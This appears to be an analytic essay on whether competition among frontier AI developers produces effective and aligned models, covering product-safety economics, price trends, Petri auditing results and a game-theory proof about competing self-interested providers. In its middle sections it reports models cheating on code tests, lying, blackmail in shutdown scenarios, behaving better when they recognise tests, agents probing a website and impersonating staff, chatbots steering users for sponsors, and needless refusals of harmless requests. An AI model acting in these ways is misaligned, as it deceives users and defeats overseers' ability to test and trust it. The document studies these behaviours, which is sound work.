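# Conditions for a competitive frontier AI market to produce effective and aligned AI systems

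## What a competitive market in frontier AI is and what it is asked to deliver

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies train these models and compete for customers. People in AI policy disagree about whether that competition tends to make the models safer or more dangerous.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that a competitive frontier market can enable effective, aligned AI only if two conditions hold. Consumers need to understand the risks and benefits of the products they choose among, and they need a range of models that differ in capability, safety and price. He considers the first condition "arguably improving" and the second "far from satisfied".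 Frazier favours more competition because he thinks concentrated industries stagnate, but the economics of product safety suggests that his two conditions are not enough.

### The market in late 2026

A developer is a company that trains frontier models, and a developer that sells access to its models is also a provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot also train their own models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 new proprietary models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. It counts 44 from the same four companies since January, or nearly one a week.

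Individuals use the models for free or pay a fixed monthly subscription. Businesses mostly pay by the token, a small piece of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, while Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. Many businesses buy through cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The companies that run these marketplaces (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) all build or sell models that compete with Claude.

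Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed models by about four months on average. Their prices are low. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

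At the other extreme, a provider may choose its buyers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells Mythos mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. So some customers want fewer safeguards and consider them a defect in the product.

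The buyers vary widely. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The most detailed data on businesses come from Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses the spending records of the finance company's own customers. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. That top 1% supplied 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If developers are disciplined by revenue, most of that discipline comes from software teams in a small number of firms, and little comes from free users.

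Governments also buy AI, and they can be difficult to sell to. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits the company had placed on military use of its technology. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. Hindustan Times reports that each side has won one ruling and that appeals are pending.

### Effective, aligned with the user, aligned with society

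A model is effective if it reliably does the tasks buyers want at a price they can pay. TechCentral.ie cites a calculation by the research company Morningstar that the cost of processing a given amount of text, at a constant level of performance, fell 97%, from 17 dollars at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. This price drop is not evidence that the models behave well or badly.

"Aligned" needs a more careful definition, because a model can do what one person wants and still harm another. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes the goals of the entity operating it. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including any harm it causes others.

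The first of these needs a small adjustment because the operator and the user in this market are often different people. For example, a retailer's shopping assistant that steers customers towards the most expensive item achieves the retailer's goal but works against the customer. A model is therefore aligned with the user if it acts on what the user wants and would endorse on reflection, rather than on the provider's aims or its own. The condition "on reflection" excludes a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions, even if they enjoy the flattery. A model is aligned with society if it also avoids harming people who are not party to the purchase.

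A model can easily have some of these properties and lack others. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email for a paying scammer is effective and aligned with its user, but the person who opens the email bears the loss. A model that refuses a harmless request fails its user without protecting anyone. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has the same structure, regardless of who was right, because the customer wanted uses that the seller had restricted.

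### The product-safety baseline

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI) summarises what economists know about when markets make products safe and applies it to AI companies. The argument starts with a firm that knows how dangerous its product is, and buyers who either know before they buy or learn from the harm it does afterwards. Buyers prefer safer products, so they refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them. The firm therefore earns back what it spends on safety, up to the point where another dollar would spare buyers less than a dollar of harm. The risk of reputational damage, lawsuits or regulation also encourages it to spend on safety. If the product harms nobody besides the firm and its buyers, the amount the firm spends on safety is also best for society.

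This result depends on strong premises, one of which fails under information asymmetry, where the seller knows more than the buyer about the product's quality or danger. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate directly. Neural networks are even harder to evaluate, because even specialists struggle to explain why a network produced a particular output. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is a poor strategy if an accident is irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, and a firm that wrongly believes its model is safe will spend too little on safety without intending to cut corners.

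The gap is probably narrower for effectiveness, because a firm can check a seller's claims by giving the model a week of the firm's own work. That week is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, but it can show how well the model does the firm's ordinary tasks. Sellers produce most of the headline figures. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed a higher score than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks at 5% of the cost, and FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) cautions that OpenAI had chosen the terms of the comparison.

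The other premise that often fails is that the product harms only its buyers. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the price. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Similarly, when a court system buys AI software to predict whether an accused person will reoffend, the accused suffers from its errors.

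The baseline also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this of real companies but adopt it as a kind of worst case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Such a duty permits a firm to spend more on safety than its customers will pay for, but does not provide the money to do so.

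### A safeguard with a price

A hypothetical example shows when the baseline holds and when it fails. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 dollars per user and prevents 3 dollars of expected harm to the user and 5 dollars of expected harm to outsiders.

An informed buyer will pay up to 3 dollars extra for a model with the safeguard. The developer can add it for 2 dollars, so it does. Competition between developers pushes the extra charge down towards 2 dollars, and the buyer keeps most of the 1 dollar difference. Outsiders get their 5 dollars of protection as a by-product.

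Now suppose the buyer notices only 1 dollar of the benefit. The safeguard still costs 2 dollars, which no developer can recover from the buyer, so no developer builds it even though it is worth 8 dollars in total. Giving the buyer better information would fix this.

Finally, suppose the safeguard costs 6 dollars. It is still worth building, because its total benefit is 8 dollars. But even a perfectly informed buyer will pay no more than 3 dollars, because the other 5 dollars of benefit go to somebody else.

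A safeguard has a benefit to the user, *u*, a benefit to outsiders, *e*, and a cost, *c*. The part of the user's benefit that the buyer notices and cares about is *b*. Society gains from the safeguard whenever *u + e > c*, but a developer who depends on customers for the money builds it only when *b > c*. The market therefore leaves out every safeguard whose cost lies between *b* and *u + e*, even though society would gain from it.

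### The conditions

Five conditions follow, each of which closes part of that gap or keeps it from widening.

1. *Information.* Buyers can tell safer models from more dangerous ones, and developers know the dangers of their own models. This brings *b* up towards *u*.

2. *Preference.* Buyers who know about a safeguard want it enough to pay for it, after counting what it takes away from them. Suppose the 2-dollar safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests, and the nuisance is worth 2 dollars to the user. The net benefit to the buyer falls to 1 dollar and the sale fails, although society would still come out 4 dollars ahead. The nuisance is real: Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some Claude users balked at the guardrails on Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic has since worked on the problem and claims about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests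 for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. That figure leaves open whether more harmful requests now get through as well.

3. *Entry and choice.* Entry is the arrival of a new developer whose models buyers accept as alternatives to the existing ones. If every current provider omits the safeguard, a newcomer can offer it for 2 dollars and win the customers who value it at 3, provided that it can raise the money to train a frontier model and that customers can move without great expense. Large firms already spread their purchases: The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 executives, run by an investor in OpenAI, in which 81% of companies used three or more model families. A free user has no price to offer, and leaving is the only pressure he or she can apply. The condition matters less than enthusiasts for competition may suppose, however,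 because a monopolist could also charge 3 dollars for something that costs 2. Askell and colleagues expect that a lack of rivals would reduce the market incentive for safety without eliminating it.

4. *Costs that return to the firm.* Developers pay for at least part of the harm their models do to outsiders, through liability, insurance or regulation. Take the 6-dollar safeguard and an informed buyer who contributes 3. The developer builds it once it expects to pay more than 3 of the 5 dollars of outside harm, or 60%. If the buyer notices only 1 dollar of benefit, the developer would have to bear all 5 dollars just to break even. Liability towards outsiders can therefore make up for some ignorance among buyers, but it has to be much stricter to do so.

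5. *Rivalry that does not reward haste.* Suppose the 2-dollar safeguard takes an extra month of testing, and a developer that releases a month after its rivals loses sales worth 2 dollars per user. The private cost is now 4 dollars and the informed buyer still pays only 3, so the developer skips the test. Had all the developers waited, none would have lost those sales, which is why Askell and colleagues treat the matter as a collective action problem. They concede that it depends on an advantage to moving first, and that late movers in many industries do better. Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously, since its prospectus warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, as TechCentral.ie reports.

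Frazier's two conditions correspond to the first and third of these. He also expects buyers to prefer the safer of two equally capable models. This is the easiest case of the second condition, because the buyer gives up nothing by choosing safety.

In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also proposed a list of seven principles, for the market in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Five (access to inputs, diversity of business models, choice, flexibility to switch, and fair dealing) concern entry and choice. Transparency concerns information. Accountability comes closest to the fourth condition, but its wording covers outputs provided to consumers and does not mention outsiders. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a revised list of six principles, without a separate one for flexibility. Neither list has a principle about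 the speed of release.

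## The case that competition makes AI better and safer

Frazier argues for competition mainly by describing what happens without it. An industry can become concentrated because a few firms absorb their rivals, or because regulation makes it too expensive for newcomers to enter. He expects stagnation in either case and gives an American example of each.

### The telegraph and the drug industry

In the nineteenth century, Western Union acquired its young competitors and defended its position by arguing that the country needed a seamless telegraph network. Frazier cites Gardiner Hubbard, who wrote in 1883 that the company was "a signal failure" as a telegraph for the people. Sending twenty words cost 25 cents in England, while sending ten cost 38 cents in the United States, about three times as much per word. Regulators occasionally intervened, but they largely failed and sometimes strengthened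 the company. Americans got a real alternative only when a new communications technology arrived.

The prices suggest that Western Union overcharged, but they are poor evidence that competition lowers prices. The British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870, so the cheap English telegrams also came from a single supplier. They also travelled shorter distances.

Frazier uses the drug industry to show how regulation can concentrate a market. He blames clinical trial requirements and slow reviews by the Food and Drug Administration for keeping small developers out, which leaves large firms free to rely on proven remedies. He also draws on W. Kip Viscusi, who described how product regulation can make people less safe. For example, an existing drug might kill 10 patients in 10,000 while a new one would kill 5, but through an unfamiliar side effect. A regulator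 who worries more about unfamiliar risks may hold the new drug back, and five more patients in every 10,000 die during the delay. Frazier expects vague liability rules to have the same effect in AI, with developers keeping to established architectures and training methods even where an untested method would be safer. He admits that lighter drug regulation might harm more patients through side effects, but he wants regulators to give equal weight to the patients harmed by delay.

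The example works only if somebody knows that the new drug kills 5 patients and not 50, and people learn this from clinical trials. Without trials, doctors and patients would lack the knowledge that Frazier himself requires buyers to have. His argument is therefore a better case for faster and cheaper testing than for less testing.

### How buyers would reward safety

Frazier expects customers to press for safety in a market with many suppliers. Companies that buy AI have a lot to lose from an incident, so their boards, chief executives and insurers should examine a model's risks before the company signs a contract. He suggests that corporate leaders may therefore adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than some versions of ChatGPT, even where the two are about equally capable.

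He thinks buyers also underestimate the risks of *not* using AI. Waymo claims that its driverless cars have a much better safety record than human drivers, yet some policymakers have proposed banning such cars. If buyers hear only about the dangers of a new product, they may stay with a more dangerous old one.

The condition Frazier calls unmet is the range of models, chiefly because OpenAI dominates the consumer market. He also concedes that having many frontier developers may make the worst outcomes more likely, such as losing control of a model or having its weights stolen. He accepts this trade-off because he considers harm from new technology possible but harm from concentration a "guarantee". Two historical cases cannot support a guarantee, especially since one of them, the telegraph, is ambiguous. Frontier AI itself offers better evidence of concentration's effects, since only a few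 companies train the leading models.

### Changes of lead

Frontier models have kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and that the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

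The count of 17 probably overstates the rivalry between companies, because companies sometimes break their own records. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and o3-pro later follows o3. Some changes of lead are also within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 by 144.6 points to 142.7, but their 90% confidence intervals overlap.

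Even so, a company with a seven-week lead must keep improving its models to stay ahead. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, which makes it hard to profit for long from any fixed level of capability. Rivalry among a few large firms seems to have been enough to keep the technology improving. This counts against Frazier's claim that concentration guarantees stagnation, though it is consistent with his more basic view that companies improve their products when rivals threaten them.

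A high score does not yet mean that a model is effective at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Falling prices

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper vary widely, mostly because researchers hold different things constant. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching milestones that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though Epoch doubted that the fastest declines would last.

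Token prices can mislead, because newer models often reason at length and use many more tokens to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT FutureTech, therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It finds that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

Both of these methods follow the cheapest good models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead indexes the whole market for text and code, using 21,024 posted prices adjusted for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the number of tokens each model uses per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well. Zhu therefore could not establish whether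 the price per task had risen or fallen, and withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper.

The table converts each estimate into the price, one year later, of something that cost $1.

| Estimate | What it follows | Price a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Models that match GPT-4 on science questions | 2.5 cents |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | about 8 cents |
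| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 10 to 20 cents |
| Zhu, per token | Posted prices across the market, adjusted for capability | 60 cents (interval 41 to 90) |
| Zhu, per task | Posted prices multiplied by tokens used | not established |

The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so Zhu's result does not refute Epoch's 13-fold annual decline (8 cents in the table). A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model may get something like Epoch's rate. A buyer who stays with the same model saves little, since Zhu finds that the posted prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year. All of the 40% decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

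Most of the new models behind the biggest monthly drops in the price index came from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. The main exception was the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, which accounted for about a third of the drop in February 2025. The figures do not show that new developers drove prices down, though OpenAI may well have released its small models with rivals in mind. The index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

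Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to make a rough estimate of how much of the price decline is due to competition. Because rival hosts can all offer the same open-weight model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. If closed models get cheaper faster, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. On science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight models, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition. On mathematics, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7, which leaves about 2.5. The confidence intervals overlap on both tests, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Better algorithms account for about a 3-fold fall each year. Competition may also be why companies look for better algorithms, but this method cannot test that.

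More direct evidence that AI companies respond to competitors comes from August 2026, when Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that customers were moving to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

The newest capabilities have become more expensive over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rise to models taking on longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models still cost about 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate.

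### Petri and the fall in misalignment

Models can become cheaper and more capable without behaving any better. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has improved their behaviour too. He thinks the pressure to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build tools that find and correct misalignment.

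He says little about how the incentive works, but one mechanism is plausible. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code. A customer who pays for working software and gets software that merely passes its tests has reason to complain or leave, which gives the developer a commercial reason to fix the problem. In such cases, effectiveness and alignment with the user largely coincide.

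Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An AI model called the auditor then acts out the situation with the model being tested, called the target, by playing the users and simulating any software tools. The situation might involve customers on an illegal online market, or an imminent shutdown that the target can prevent only by harming people. Over many turns, the auditor tries to get the target to deceive, flatter, sabotage or assist a crime. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial with 111 instructions on 14 frontier models, in which the tool elicited deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

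In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, describes how the results of this kind of auditing changed during 2025. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and that Opus 4.5 improved on it again in November. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own takes harmful steps such as blackmail, fell to essentially zero. Google's and OpenAI's models also improved, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, calling it "a different story altogether".

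The comparison starts shortly after developers began to rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Leike recalls that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot" and that early versions of Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. The improvement later in 2025 was therefore partly a recovery from problems that had come with the push for more capable models.

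### Did competition cause the improvement?

Rinehart shows that alignment improved while companies competed, but not that competition caused the improvement. Leike attributes it to particular additions to the training data and does not mention market pressure. Earlier in the year he had been worried enough about the trend to write an internal memo, and he seems to have been motivated by the danger itself. Petri came out of a research fellowship programme, and Anthropic gave it away to everyone, including its rivals. A company that saw alignment mainly as a way to beat competitors would have had reason to keep its best measuring tool to itself, although publishing it may have helped Anthropic's reputation.

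The xAI exception is also a problem for Rinehart's explanation. xAI competed in the same market but, by his own account, did not improve in the same way. Competition alone was therefore not enough, and something else, such as more demanding customers or staff who cared more, must explain why some companies responded and xAI did not.

Leike emphasises that simple interventions worked very well. In terms of the earlier formula, *c* was small, so even a modest *b* would have made the work worthwhile. The 2025 trend may show that developers fix problems when the fix is easy, but it gives little reason to think that competition would lead them to adopt a safeguard that delays a release by months or makes the model noticeably less useful.

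### Grading one's own models

Anthropic built the tool, used it on its own models, and used the results to guide their training. Leike considers the scores very imperfect but the best measure available. They could mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic investigated this by examining its models' internal workings. It found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress. He does not claim this for other companies' models, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.2 less reliable.

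Developers may also fix only the problems they measure. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed tests become less useful as test material leaks into training data or models outgrow the tests. Petri partly addresses this by letting researchers invent new situations quickly. But a later study on Anthropic's research blog used Petri to test models in newly invented workplace scenarios and still found concerning behaviour, even though the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

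Researchers outside the company are less impressed with current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that much of what they do is best understood as pursuing *apparent* success at the task. It attributes this mainly to poor reinforcement learning rather than deliberate sabotage. If this is right, it is a serious problem for the market argument, because customers who judge work by how finished it looks will pay for apparent success as readily as for real success. Many customers will not check the work closely enough to catch the cheating.

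AI agents also caused trouble outside simulations in October 2026. During an alignment evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs, they probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but they did not access any private data.

Still, there is evidence of improvement beyond Petri. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though its author does not think the improvement has kept up with the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but considers the harder problem unsolved. It seems fair to accept that the leading developers' models behaved better at the end of 2025 than in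 the spring, but it is much less certain how well they behave in situations nobody has tested.

### Learning from mistakes

Rinehart connects this record with Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky argued that people often cannot know in advance whether a measure will make them safer, so a society has to search for safety by trying things and correcting its mistakes. He favoured resilience (absorbing shocks and recovering) over anticipation (predicting and preventing harm) because each correction adds knowledge that makes later corrections easier. On this view, halting AI development because the next step might be dangerous would also halt the learning needed to manage the danger. Frazier prefers a decentralised, self-correcting market for much the same reason, and more developers would mean more experiments.

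The approach works only if people can survive its mistakes. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and nobody could undo an engineered pandemic.

If each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 generations is about 18%. If the risk starts at 1% but the lessons from each generation halve the risk of the next, the cumulative chance stays below 2% however many generations follow. But if models become dangerous faster than developers learn, the cumulative chance over 20 generations exceeds 18%. Whether trial and error is a good policy or a terrible one therefore depends on how fast developers learn relative to how fast capability grows.

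Rinehart admits that he does not know whether learning will keep pace, and that the 2025 trend may not continue once models are ten times as capable. Leike's reason for doubt is that much of researchers' work depends on understanding what models produce, which they can still do with current models. He calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things that researchers cannot follow, errors will be harder to notice and may do more harm.

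Frazier would answer that delay has victims too, as it does with drugs. This is a fair point about ordinary harms, where one can weigh the people a product injures against the people it saves. But an irreversible disaster would also remove the chance to correct later mistakes, the main advantage he claims for a decentralised market. One developer could be enough to cause such a disaster. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) argues that people are only as safe as the least safe model. If so, better behaviour at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not make up for a dangerous model from xAI, or from one of the new developers Frazier wants in the market.

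## A proof that competing providers with bad aims can still serve the user

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of competition, which is hard to separate from the other changes of 2025. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user who can choose among several self-interested providers may do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned model, even if each provider would mislead her if it had no rivals. The proof requires that the providers' aims differ in a particular way and that the user can find out which model serves her best. It covers only alignment with the user.

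### The players and the order of play

Suppose a doctor is choosing a treatment. The best choice depends on something she does not know, such as which disease the patient has, and several AI models have information about it. Her payoff, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on her choice and on the unknown fact.

Each provider's payoff depends on the same two things. For example, a drug company that sponsors a medical chatbot profits when the doctor prescribes its drug, whether she followed advice from its own chatbot or a rival's.

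Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its model will reply to anything the doctor might write, given what the model knows. In practice, the rule is a deployed model with its trained parameters, safety filters and refusal policy. The doctor then tries all the models and uses only the one that would give her the highest average payoff over the cases she expects to see. A hospital does roughly the same when it tests several products before signing a contract with one supplier.

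Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, meaning sets of conversation rules in which no provider can gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. They compare the doctor's payoff in equilibrium with what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider, whose payoff is identical to hers.

### The market alignment condition

If every provider wanted the same bad thing, competition between them would not help the doctor. The market alignment condition rules this out. Write *U* for the user's payoff and *P₁*, …, *Pₙ* for the payoffs of the *n* providers. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights *w₁*, …, *wₙ*, none of them negative and together summing to 1, and a constant *k*, such that for every action and every state of the world

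|*w₁P₁* + … + *wₙPₙ* + *k* − *U*| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, shifted by a constant, is always within ε of the user's payoff. Nobody has to know the weights. Every provider's aims may be far from the user's, as long as their biases cancel out.

A new provider never makes the condition harder to meet, since it can always receive a weight of zero. But it helps only if its aims differ from those of existing providers. This argument requires variety in providers' aims, rather than the variety among models that Frazier asks for.

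Biases may cancel because the providers' commercial interests conflict, as with rival drug companies. They may also cancel because every developer tries to serve the user and misses at random, in which case the simple average of many models comes close to her payoff. The number of models this takes is discouraging for a market with few developers. Even with only two possible actions and two possible states of the world, the paper's formula gives 254 independent models for 95% confidence that the error is no larger than 0.1. The formula is cautious, and well-chosen weights can do better than a simple average. However, developers who train on similar data with similar methods probably share some errors, and averaging more models does not remove shared errors.

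### Two drug makers

The paper describes a medical market of this kind but gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Companies A and B each sponsor a model. Drug A is right for half of all patients and drug B for the other half. Both models can identify the right drug for each patient, but the doctor cannot. The doctor's payoff is 0.4 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 if she prescribes the wrong one. Each sponsor gets the doctor's payoff, plus another 0.6 if she prescribes its drug.

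The doctor always prescribes exactly one of the two drugs, so her payoff always equals the average of the sponsors' payoffs minus 0.3. The market alignment condition therefore holds with ε = 0, even though each sponsor cares more about selling its drug than about the patient.

Suppose first that A has no rival. If its model honestly recommends the right drug, A gets 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7. If the model recommends drug A to everyone, A gets 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 = 0.8, so A steers the doctor toward drug A. The doctor has no better information, so she may as well follow the advice. She gets 0.2, the same as she would get by tossing a coin.

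*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a lone provider more generally. In its model, the user guesses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and the provider wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the provider's best strategy leaves her no more accurate than she would be without the provider. If the answers are correlated, she may get more of them right, but at most 50% more.

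When B enters, the doctor never prescribes drug B as long as she uses A's steering model, and B gets only 0.2. If B offers an honest model, she discovers in testing that it gives her 0.4 and switches to it, and B gets 0.7. A cannot win her back by steering, because no model can offer her more than 0.4.

Instead of being fully honest, B could recommend its own drug almost always and be only slightly more honest than A, which would win the doctor and earn B nearly 0.8. But A could then win the doctor back in the same way. Whenever the doctor gets less than 0.4, the sponsors' payoffs add up to less than 1.4, so at least one of them gets less than the 0.7 it could get by being honest. The only stable outcome is therefore for the doctor to get honest advice.

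### The proof by deviation

Theorem 6 of the paper extends this reasoning to any number of providers. In every Nash equilibrium, the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user falls short of the aligned benchmark by more than 2ε.
2. Let any one provider switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user tests the new model, finds it better than her current one and chooses it. What she does from then on is the same whichever provider made the switch.
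3. In equilibrium, no provider gains from switching. Each provider's payoff after the switch is therefore no higher than before, and neither is the weighted average of their payoffs.
4. Apart from the constant *k*, which is the same before and after, that average stays within ε of the user's payoff. If the average does not rise, her payoff can rise by at most 2ε (an error of ε before the switch and another after it).
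5. But by the first step, the switch raises her payoff by more than 2ε. This is a contradiction, so no such equilibrium exists.

The condition has to hold only for outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. For example, if no model would lead the doctor to prescribe poison, it does not matter what the providers would gain from it.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who consults all the models before each decision. The same 2ε bound holds if a perfectly aligned model could teach her which action is best. In another version, she reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the action she thinks best. She still comes close to the ideal, with further losses from her imprecise choices and from what she fails to learn. This version also requires her information to overlap with the models', so that hers is less useful once she has learned theirs.

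### When steering survives

If A sponsors both models in the example of the two drug makers, A gets 0.8 from each model by steering and 0.7 by being honest. A therefore has no reason to make either model honest, and the doctor gets 0.2. Ten more models sponsored by A would not help her. The market alignment condition now fails badly, because any weighted average of the two payoffs includes the full bonus of 0.6 for drug A. This makes ε 0.3, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

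Now suppose A and B sponsor one model each, but the doctor cannot tell the models apart and picks one at random. The condition still holds exactly, but honesty no longer wins customers. The table gives a sponsor's average payoff.

| | Rival is honest | Rival steers |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor is honest | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Sponsor steers | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each sponsor does better by steering, whatever its rival does. Both therefore steer, which gives each sponsor 0.5 and the doctor 0.2. If both were honest, each sponsor would get 0.7. The race to the bottom in this example comes entirely from the buyer's ignorance.

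The doctor does not have to be infallible, though. Suppose each sponsor must choose between complete honesty and complete steering, and the doctor picks the better model 80% of the time when the two differ. In one stable outcome, one sponsor is honest, the other steers, and she gets 0.36 on average. If she picks the better model less than 60% of the time, both steer. The theorem does not establish how often real buyers pick the better model.

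The sellers also have to respond to one another. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knew only the odds would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still persuades the judge to acquit. Because neither lawyer adjusts to the other, their differing aims don't protect the judge. Half of the guilty go free, and the judge's average payoff is 1.67, compared with 2 under full information.

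### Do providers' aims cancel in practice?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. For each, they looked for the weighted average of many imperfect "providers" that came closest to a "user" and compared it with the best single provider.

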